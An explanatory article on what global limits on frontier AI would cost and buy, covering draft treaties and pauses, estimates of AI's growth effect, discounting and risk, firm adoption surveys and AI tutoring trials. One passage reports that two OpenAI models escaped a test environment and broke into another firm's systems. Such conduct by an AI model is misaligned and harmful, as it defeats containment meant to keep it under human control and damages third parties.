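# What global limits on frontier AI would cost, and what they would buy

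## What a global limit would stop and which losses count

A global limit on frontier AI is a rule under which governments would jointly cap, pause or slow development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Supporters want one mainly because they fear AI will soon become too capable for people to control. Opponents point to what the world would give up, including faster growth, earlier cures and the money investors have already put into chips and data centres. Estimates of these losses differ enormously, mostly because analysts disagree about what AI would do without a limit.

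Calls to limit frontier AI became more specific in the second half of 2026. *AI 2040*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends that the US and China jointly delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies released a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. The statement does not yet ask any company to slow down, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). On 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San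 Francisco. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and ask for an order barring the companies from further developing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge considering such an order, or a government considering a treaty to limit development, has reason to ask what would be lost.

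### Training, inference and compute

A frontier model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training sets the weights: for weeks or months, computers repeatedly run the model on huge quantities of text and other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and many chips can do either job.

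Most proposed limits apply to training. A company that finished training a model before the limit began could keep selling it, and its customers could keep finding new uses for it.

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. More FLOP generally make a model more capable, and so do better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. Anyone who wants to hold capability constant therefore has to consider research as well as chips.

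### A cap, a pause and a slowdown

The strictest current design is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban would cover even a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

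Governments in the coalition would also locate existing AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end ones (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) outside monitored facilities. They would restrict research into better training methods, because such research makes training three times as efficient each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve what a run 81 times larger achieves today. Existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would stay in use. The halt could last for decades.

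Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement has drawbacks. The world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, the US would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. The agreement would also open some routes to authoritarian abuse, although they think it would open fewer than the present course does. They list these drawbacks without putting a figure on any of them. Their case depends little on such figures, because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable and see no plan with smaller drawbacks that would remove it. But a reader who puts the risk well below 10%, or who suspects that a shorter halt would be enough, needs the figures to judge the proposal.

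Bayesian Investor's *financial costs of an ai pause* (2026), a private investor's model of how markets would react, considers a shorter limit, a two-year pause. In this scenario, an international agency restricts large data centres from the start of 2028, with the threshold set roughly at the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training drops by 90%, and the freed compute becomes cheaper to use for inference. Bayesian Investor assumes that capabilities would still advance at a fifth of their normal speed, so the two years would bring about five months' worth of normal progress.

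The third form is a deliberate slowdown of development, and *AI 2040* is the fullest example. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of *AI 2040*'s text, explains how it would work. The US and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. Companies would keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the two countries would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on making smarter AI safe.

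Going slower still would carry risks. Treaties fall apart, and the blog cites the expiry of the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2026. The planners also assume that a cheating government could hide about 1.5% of its compute, which they calculate would give it a decisive military advantage in somewhat over a decade. Over time, better chips and algorithms would also bring dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory. The plan is slow only compared with what the planners expect without it. Rodriguez and Cox note that economic growth would still roughly double every year under the plan.

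All of these designs need wide participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Companies are in the same position with one another, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives this as the reason that staff at rival firms turned to Washington together. OpenAI did pause some of its training alone in August 2026, weeks after two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another firm's systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A company that pauses alone may lose customers, but the world loses far less, because rivals go on training and the customers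 can go to them.

### Four kinds of loss

That gap between a company's loss and the world's loss affects every estimate of what a limit would cost. A hypothetical data centre that cost $10 billion illustrates it. Half of its chips train new models, and the other half run existing models for business customers, who pay $1 billion a year. When a limit takes effect, training stops and half the chips go idle.

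The limit would only delay some of what the idle half would have produced. Suppose the next model would have helped engineers design a better battery, and the limit delays that model by two years. The world then goes without the battery for two years, which is a much smaller loss than never having it.

Other benefits are lost permanently. If the same model would have led to a cure for some disease, patients who die in those two years gain nothing when the cure arrives later. If governments never lifted a limit that was meant to be temporary, every benefit it delayed, including the battery, would also be lost permanently.

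Under a limit, the owners of a data centre that cost $10 billion to build may be unable to sell it for more than $4 billion. Economists call this a stranded asset, an investment that loses value because the use it was built for is no longer allowed or wanted. The $6 billion difference hurts the owners, but it is a poor measure of what the world has lost. The steel and labour that went into the building are gone whether or not the limit takes effect. Buyers also price a data centre by the income they expect from its future work, so an analyst who adds the fall in price to the value of the lost work counts much of the same loss twice.

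Finally, some income moves from chip owners to their customers. Owners of idle chips cut their prices to find new users, and the business customers now pay $600 million a year for computing that used to cost them $1 billion. The owners lose $400 million a year and the customers gain the same amount, so the transfer is no loss to the world as a whole. The income the owners lost was what economists call rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep an asset in its present use, and they could collect it because chips were scarce.

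Something similar applies to future data centres that a limit would prevent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *financial costs of an ai pause* points out that investment that leaves one industry goes to its next-best use. The world loses only the difference in value between the two uses, which may be large but is smaller than the whole investment. Transfers still matter politically, because people who stand to lose income have good reason to fight a limit, and Bayesian Investor built the market model partly to predict how hard they would fight.

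### What would have happened anyway

Each of these losses is a difference between the world with the limit and the counterfactual, the world without it, which nobody will ever observe.

The cost of a pause depends almost entirely on how much growth AI would have added. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and a pause removes exactly one year of AI's contribution to growth. If AI would have added a tenth of a percentage point, output a year later is $100 billion lower. If AI would have added ten points, output is $10 trillion lower, a loss a hundred times larger under the same treaty and inspections. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to the expected pace of progress and what future systems will be able to do.

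The same assumption also changes the benefit of a limit. AI strong enough to add ten percentage points to growth is probably strong enough to do great harm, while AI that adds a tenth of a point probably isn't. Astral Codex Ten accepts that if the world is only on track for a few useful innovations in the 2040s, the whole plan matters little either way. So an analyst who combines an enthusiast's growth forecast with a sceptic's risk estimate, or the reverse, needs to explain why the two belong together. Some people do believe that AI will transform the economy and that the danger is small. On their view, a limit would give up the most growth and prevent the least harm. Kokotajlo's reply, in an interview with Semafor, is that anyone who wants to enjoy the growth has to avoid the dangers that come with it.

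AI development in late 2026 also faces some restraints without a global limit. OpenAI's August pause happened without any treaty. Nolan reports that the US government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. Comparing a treaty with full-speed progress therefore overstates the losses the treaty would cause, because it includes delays that would have happened anyway.

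### Pricing time, lives and risk

To compare a cure that comes late with a catastrophe that never comes, economists need a few conversion rates.

The discount rate is the yearly rate used to scale down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At 3%, $100 arriving in a year counts as $97 today, and $100 arriving in ten years counts as $74. A high rate tends to weaken the case for a limit in two ways. It makes the loss from postponing a near-term benefit look larger, and it gives less weight to a safer distant future.

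The value of a statistical life puts a price on small changes in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to avoid, on average, one death. US agencies use about that figure. It is based on what people pay to reduce tiny risks, and there is dispute over whether it is still meaningful when the risk is that everyone dies.

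Hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month or year, provided that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.6% chance of catastrophe over ten years. The total is slightly under 10% because each year's 1% applies only if the earlier years passed without a catastrophe.

Delay increases some risks but not others. State risk builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, so at 1% a year, waiting two years adds a risk of about 2%. This risk can come from sources other than AI. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe and powerful AI might help prevent and which remain threats until such AI arrives. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, however long the advance takes. Two steps at 5% each carry a combined risk of 9.75%, whether they are a year or a decade apart.

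A pause therefore lowers step risk only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer. Suppose the next step carries a 5% risk today, the state risk is 1% a year, and a successful step would end the state risk. Waiting two years then lowers the total risk only if researchers bring the step risk below about 3% in that time. This calculation leaves out the growth and cures that waiting would delay.

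## What one year of delay would cost in economic growth

Published estimates of how much AI would add to annual economic growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than 40, so estimates of what a year's delay would cost differ just as widely.

### From a growth forecast to a price

Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and by (2 + D)% with it, and a limit holds back AI's contribution for one year. At the end of that year, the economy is about D% smaller than it would have been. After that, it grows as fast as it would have without the limit, so it stays about D% smaller.

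An economy that gets the growth boost from AI a year late catches up only after the boost has ended in the undelayed economy. If the boost is permanent, the gap never closes. If AI instead adds D percentage points to annual growth for ten years and then nothing, the undelayed economy slows down after year ten, while the delayed one grows faster for one more year. They are the same size by the end of year eleven. The delay therefore costs about D percent of income in each of ten years, and nothing after that.

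The table gives the results for a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US. In the totals, a dollar lost in year 30 counts the same as a dollar lost in year one.

| Points AI adds to yearly growth (D) | Loss in the first year | Total loss if the boost lasts ten years | Loss over 30 years if the boost never ends | Wait for each level of income if the boost never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
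| 0.07 | $21 billion | $230 billion | $860 billion | 12 days |
| 1 | $300 billion | $3.4 trillion | $14 trillion | 4 months |
| 8 | $2.4 trillion | $38 trillion | $395 trillion | 9½ months |

An economy that grows by 10% a year for 30 years ends up producing about $523 trillion a year. If that growth starts a year late, the economy produces $485 trillion, which is still 16 times what it produces today. Its people reach each level of income nine and a half months later, rather than a full year, because ordinary growth continues during the pause. An extra dollar also matters less to people that rich, which is one reason economists discount sums like the $395 trillion.

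The table probably overstates the cost of most real designs because it assumes that a year's limit removes a whole year of AI's contribution. Firms would keep finding uses for existing models, and in Bayesian Investor's scenario the models would also keep slowly improving.

### Where the estimates of D come from

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. His 2024 paper put AI's contribution at about 0.07 percentage points a year, according to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Acemoglu estimates what share of the economy's tasks AI can profitably take over within ten years and multiplies it by the average saving on those tasks. The result is the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and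 capital.

Acemoglu's estimates had hardly changed by June 2026, when he expected AI to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term and to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Those figures imply an average saving of about 11% on the automated tasks. GDP would rise more, by 1% to 1.5%, because higher productivity also attracts investment.

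The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that Acemoglu had excluded any gains from better science because they might not arrive within ten years. If many of them arrive in years 10 to 15, Cowen wrote, the estimate is misleading even if its wording is defensible. This matters for the cost of a pause because a limit on frontier models would hold back the systems most likely to do new science, and Acemoglu's estimate counts that loss as zero.

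Others have used his method and got much higher estimates. Anthropic applied it to records of how people use its model Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two calculations. Karger and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points from a different count of the tasks that AI can do. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many tasks the economist thinks AI can handle, and how well.

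*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, collects eight estimates of how far AI would raise the level of GDP, ranging from about 1% to 45%. Goldman Sachs expects 7% after ten years, or 0.7 points a year. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements puts the gain at 20% to 45% over the same period, or roughly 1.8 to 3.8 points a year. All eight estimates assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The council lists separately a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in whose model the economy grows by 45% each year if machines can do every human task.

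Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models the step from partial to full replacement. In what Sytsma calls Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never works without them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job a person can, including research, and firms can make more of them by buying more compute. Output in both worlds follows the same equation:

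Y = Kᵅ × [A × (H + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people one agent can replace. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. In Tool World N is zero, so growth depends on population size and on how fast human researchers, with some help from AI, raise A. In Agent World the agents add to both the workforce and research, and part of the extra output pays for more agents.

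Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges (ω, for example, from 1 to 10). Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was only 2.6 points, because a minority of runs had explosive growth that pulled the average up. Those runs also raise the report's headline result, that Agent World's economy is 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. At the median growth rates, it would be about 65% larger.

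Sytsma also calculates the value of moving the date when agents can start multiplying one year earlier, which is the closest published estimate of what a year's delay would cost. In the median run, at a discount rate of 8%, the value is 60% of a year's GDP, or about $1.4 trillion per month. It is below about 20% of GDP in 5% of runs and above 380% in another 5%.

The median probably overstates the cost of delaying AI. Sytsma calculates it by subtracting each year's output in Agent World from the next year's, so it includes all the growth between the two years, even the 2% that Tool World would have had anyway. At the median growth rates, this ordinary growth makes up more than two-fifths of the difference. Without it, the 60% would shrink to roughly a third of GDP, which is still about $10 trillion for a $30 trillion economy.

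### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues instead surveyed 69 economists, 52 professionals from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days.

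The median economist expected growth of 2.0% a year in the late 2020s under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. The gap of 1.3 points is a reasonable stand-in for D if a limit kept the world in the slow scenario instead of the rapid one, though a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too. For the late 2040s, the median forecast under rapid progress was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI professionals. No group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some theorists discuss.

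Karger and colleagues then broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Differences over how far AI will advance accounted for 0.3% of it, and differences over what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This is evidence against thezvi's view that people mostly disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. Two economists can agree that AI will soon outperform people at most tasks and still disagree by several points about D.

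There are reasons to doubt the survey's low forecasts. The forecasting website prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have anchored the answers. Respondents may also have pictured different AI systems when they imagined "rapid" progress.

### Bottlenecks

Most of the difference between a D of 1 and a D of 40 comes from fairly simple arithmetic. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work to make a product, and AI takes over 80 of them, instantly and for free. People still have to do the other 20, so the same staff can make at most five times as many products. The limit rises to ten times as many if AI takes over 90 hours, and a hundred times if it takes over 99. It disappears only when AI takes over all 100. The last few hours therefore matter far more than the first 80, so forecasters who think people will always have to do some of the work get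 very different answers from those who don't.

Sytsma's simulations show the same pattern in research. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of all researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Those in which agents made up 90% or more were growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045.

Physical capital is another bottleneck. In Sytsma's equation, doubling the workforce without adding machines or buildings raises output by only 57%. The agents also need chips and electricity. Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

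Rules and politics also slow things down. If a city takes three years to approve a power line, a model that designs the line in an afternoon saves little time. The economist John Cochrane said on a Cato Institute podcast that governments mostly slow new technology to protect somebody's income, citing the fight between taxis and Uber. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth from very capable AI was that firms take a long time to adopt new technology. Several pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

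Bottlenecks also reduce the economic cost of a pause. If approving a new power line is the slowest step, a year without better models costs little growth, because the city can use that year to approve the line. The cost is high when model capability is the main constraint on growth.

### Which forecasts have held up

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. In the survey's *slow* scenario, AI in 2030 handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI has roughly reached the slow scenario four years early, at least in software. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but its growth forecasts were hardly different.

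This weakens Acemoglu's estimate, because its main input is the number of tasks AI can profitably do. He replied in June that current models still fail at too much real work, especially where it takes human judgement. He added that very large gains would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and that he doubted it was near. His forecast therefore depends partly on how fast capabilities improve, which sceptics have been underestimating.

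Growth forecasts are harder to score. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). If AI caused all of the extra 1.3 percentage points, D would already be nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure. But this is one year's data, and productivity growth varies for many reasons. Cochrane still saw AI "everywhere except in the productivity statistics". In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, the economist Alex Imas finds gains mostly in small-scale studies and considers AI agents too new to show up in national figures.

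The Council of Economic Advisers thinks AI spending is already evidence against the lowest forecasts, because it added 1.3% to US GDP, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. But GDP includes spending on I-beams and chips whether or not the finished data centre ever makes anyone more productive, so the figure is weak evidence about D.

Based on this record, a D of 0.07 looks too low. A D of 8 would raise growth to the bottom of the 10% to 20% range that Cochrane's interviewer attributed to technologists. Nothing in the national accounts so far supports that value, and reaching it would require removing most of the bottlenecks. A D of about 1 is easier to defend for the next few years. It is close to the gap between the economists' scenarios and to the extra productivity growth of 2025, though neither rules out much higher values later.

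### Clancy's trillion dollars and Krier's argument

Even small values of D add up to large sums. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), Matt Clancy asked what it would be worth if US income per person grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, then by 2% every year after that. Clancy is an economist at the Abundance and Growth Fund, which makes grants to speed up progress.

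US income per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1% comes to $90. Across 340 million people that is $30.6 billion in the first year. The economy stays 0.1% larger afterwards, because later technology builds on earlier technology. The average American is about 40 and has some 25 years left to work, and over those years the gain adds up to $765 billion. Clancy adds $479 billion for slightly longer lives, for a total of about $1.2 trillion.

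This version leaves out discounting, population growth and everyone not yet born. Clancy's fuller model includes them and also gives $1.2 trillion. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the web tool based on that model, compares two paths for the economy over 300 years and measures the gain as the cash people would need today to be equally well off without it.

In June the AI policy researcher Séb Krier applied the calculation to a pause. Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier* (2026) reproduced his comment, in which he wrote that talk of pausing AI makes him think of the enormous value lost over time, the extra poverty and the deaths from delayed medical advances. He allowed that some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but wanted the "evidentiary bar" to be "pretty high".

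The sum does show that a pause could be expensive even if AI is overhyped and turns out to be a fairly ordinary technology. Clancy's 0.1 points is close to Acemoglu's estimate of what AI adds in a year, and at 0.07 points the income part alone would still exceed $500 billion.

In Clancy's example, the economy never gets back the extra 0.1% it misses, but a pause has that effect only if it destroys a year of AI progress. If it postpones the progress, the delayed economy catches up once the boost has ended. In Clancy's simple arithmetic, a D of 1 that the economy loses for good costs about $7.7 trillion in income over 25 years. If the economy recovers it after ten years, the cost is $3.1 trillion, or 40% as much.

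Recovery could also come sooner. Chips that would have trained new models may pile up during a pause, and researchers may keep finding better methods, so AI could advance unusually fast once the limit ends. If AI's contribution returned to its original path within three years, a D of 1 would cost less than $1 trillion in total.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people would see the catch-up jump coming and might be too frightened of it to lift the limit. They might then renew the pause again and again. Each further year would add another D percent to the gap, and after ten years at a D of 1 the economy would be about 9% smaller than it would have been. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave less to catch up on because it also restricts chips and training research. That would make the restart safer, but the economy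 would stay behind for longer.

Krier's point about poverty holds even if GDP fully recovers. Someone who stays poor during the delay and dies before GDP catches up never gets those gains. But Clancy values progress that everybody shares, and AI's gains may be more concentrated. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the richest tenth of US households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050 under rapid progress, up from 71% in 2023. Growth of that kind would help the poor less than Clancy's $90 per person.

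### A sum with no risk in it

Clancy's calculation leaves out the chance that faster progress leads to disaster, which is the whole reason for considering a pause on AI. *On the value of advancing progress*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2024), shows that the value of speeding up progress can depend heavily on whether doing so also brings forward humanity's end. Suppose all progress moves forward by one year. If humanity still ends on the same date, people are better off in every year until then. If the end also comes a year sooner, because some dangerous technology arrives earlier, humanity reaches later, better years sooner but goes through the same history minus one year.

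Ord's argument shows that the same year of faster progress can be a gain or a loss, depending on something Clancy's calculation leaves out. But the argument doesn't show that a pause would cost nothing, because it concerns progress as a whole and a limit would hold back only one technology.

Sytsma also leaves it out, assuming that the agents in Agent World have already been made safe. But Sytsma then estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify giving up agents until 2045, depending on how much the person deciding dislikes risk. Sytsma calls this threshold "relatively modest" for a policy that might prevent human extinction. The threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's GDP if the difference in growth continues after 2045.

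The one-year figures work the same way and can be used to quantify Krier's high bar. If the boost lasts ten years and the economy then catches up, a one-year pause would need to give the US safety benefits worth about $3.4 trillion to be justified at a D of 1, and about $38 trillion at a D of 8.

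## What remains available if AI is frozen at its 2026 level

A pause would cost much less than sums like $3.4 trillion if the models released by the end of 2026 can provide most of what people expect from AI over the next few years. Most firms have barely started using these models.

Charlie Guthmann's *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (2026) describes a version of this freeze in which frontier training stops and anyone can download the weights of models as good as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. Developers can still improve the software around the models, firms can reorganise, and engineers can make data centres more efficient. Each team can also keep adjusting the weights, using perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year. Guthmann asks how much this would lower growth in GDP and in AI capabilities over one year, five years or longer, and had seen no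 great analysis of the question. No one has tried such a freeze, but there is a fair amount of evidence on how firms and schools use existing models.

### What would still improve

Developers call the software around a model a harness. It gives the model tools and instructions and can check its work. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time finishes the whole task correctly about 60% of the time. If the harness tests every step and fixes four out of five errors, the success rate rises to about 90% with the same model weights. This works well for computer code, because a program can test it, but less well for business strategy.

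Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on examples from one field, such as an insurer's past claims. Some limits would allow less of it than Guthmann does. For a model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the original compute would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference would also keep getting cheaper. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimate that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew about 24-fold in 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI. Spending on compute rose only from $90 billion to $219 billion, and the price of a given level of capability fell almost as fast as output rose. Under a freeze, prices would still fall somewhat because chips and data centres would keep improving. But prices also fall when companies train small new models that match last year's large ones, and a limit that covered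 training research would prevent much of that decline.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes two futures roughly like this one, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", in which AI progress slows. The economy gains very little in Slow Burn, where few organisations adopt AI, and modestly in Open Frontier, where many do. Open Frontier also has more job losses, and security measures struggle to contain many of the harms. Guthmann's freeze looks more like Open Frontier, since nobody can recall weights that millions of people have downloaded. A pause that left the weights with the companies would be easier to police but might spread the benefits more slowly.

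### Why the gains arrive late

When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came decades later, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Rebuilding the factories took most of that time.

AI also requires a lot of work before it raises productivity. Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $10 million of goods a year. For one year, five of its staff stop producing goods and instead clean up records, rewrite procedures and train colleagues. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The five have built something valuable, but most of that value is missing from the accounts because the firm can't sell what they built. Two years later, the same 100 people produce $11 million. Economists call this dip and rise the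 productivity J-curve.

A freeze would not undo the rise, because the firm has already paid for it. It might even lead hesitant firms to start. A robot maker that expects a much better model next year has a reason to delay choosing a design, and a freeze would remove that reason.

The J-curve is also a convenient excuse for poor returns, because a technology that will never pay off can look the same in this year's accounts as one that will pay off in five years.

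### What firms have gained so far

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so the older and newer figures are hard to compare. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that pace, three-quarters of businesses would be using AI in about six years. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) puts the share at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

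A firm counts as an AI user even if it has gained nothing from the technology. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

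The Census Bureau got a similar answer on jobs. In its survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their total employment, and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and cuts.

Some companies are disappointed with AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. An AI consultant also described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. But even a 5% saving across a whole economy would be enormous, so part of the disappointment is about price and inflated expectations. Inference could still get cheaper under a freeze, which would help with the price.

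These surveys miss some of the value. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that GDP mostly leaves out the benefit people get from free chatbots. But the surveys do show that most firms had gained little they could measure by early 2026.

These numbers have two possible explanations. Most of the value of existing models may still be to come, which would be good news for supporters of a pause. Or existing models may not be much use to most firms, in which case the gains would have to come from better models, and a freeze would lose nearly all of them. A case where people used similar AI in different ways can help distinguish the two.

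### AI tutors

The largest gain in a school came from Sierra Leone. In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly assigned half of 48 mathematics classrooms to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, had pupils work through it in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

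*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Struggling pupils practised maths on Khan Academy, with an AI tutor available at a click. Their scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil asked it for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Most of the pupils' messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

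*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland that randomly gave some of 30 instructors an AI assistant for their classes in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of those students ever opened it. If the harm came only from using it, the average user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, which is implausible because many of them opened it only once. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. The trial is better evidence that access alone doesn't help than that AI tutors do harm.

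A larger university trial got the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, which enrolled 7,200 students in all. The instructors built practice tutors, business simulations and role-plays, and scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations.

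The way teachers used AI probably explains much of the difference between these results, but the trials can't prove it. The pupils differed in age and country, and an AI tutor may help more where qualified teachers are scarce. Sierra Leone's pupils also had newer models than the one behind Maryland's assistant, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

An experiment in India comes closer to isolating the effect of use, though it tested ordinary educational software. All 83 schools had Khan Academy, and some also got help running the sessions. In their paper on the experiment, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal argue that such software often disappoints because schools struggle to fit it into their routines.

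Even without a new frontier model, developers could also do more to get pupils to use a tutor. In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically on the exercise page. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona district where pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon of their teacher, and half of 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week with it.

### Electricity in 1880

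Some opponents of a pause compare it to stopping electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later ones came to depend on it. These opponents expect AI to become able to replace human labour and to raise growth rates at least tenfold. If they are right, a government that stopped AI would give up nearly all the growth it could have had, and could no longer say that it supports technology in general and is making a single exception.

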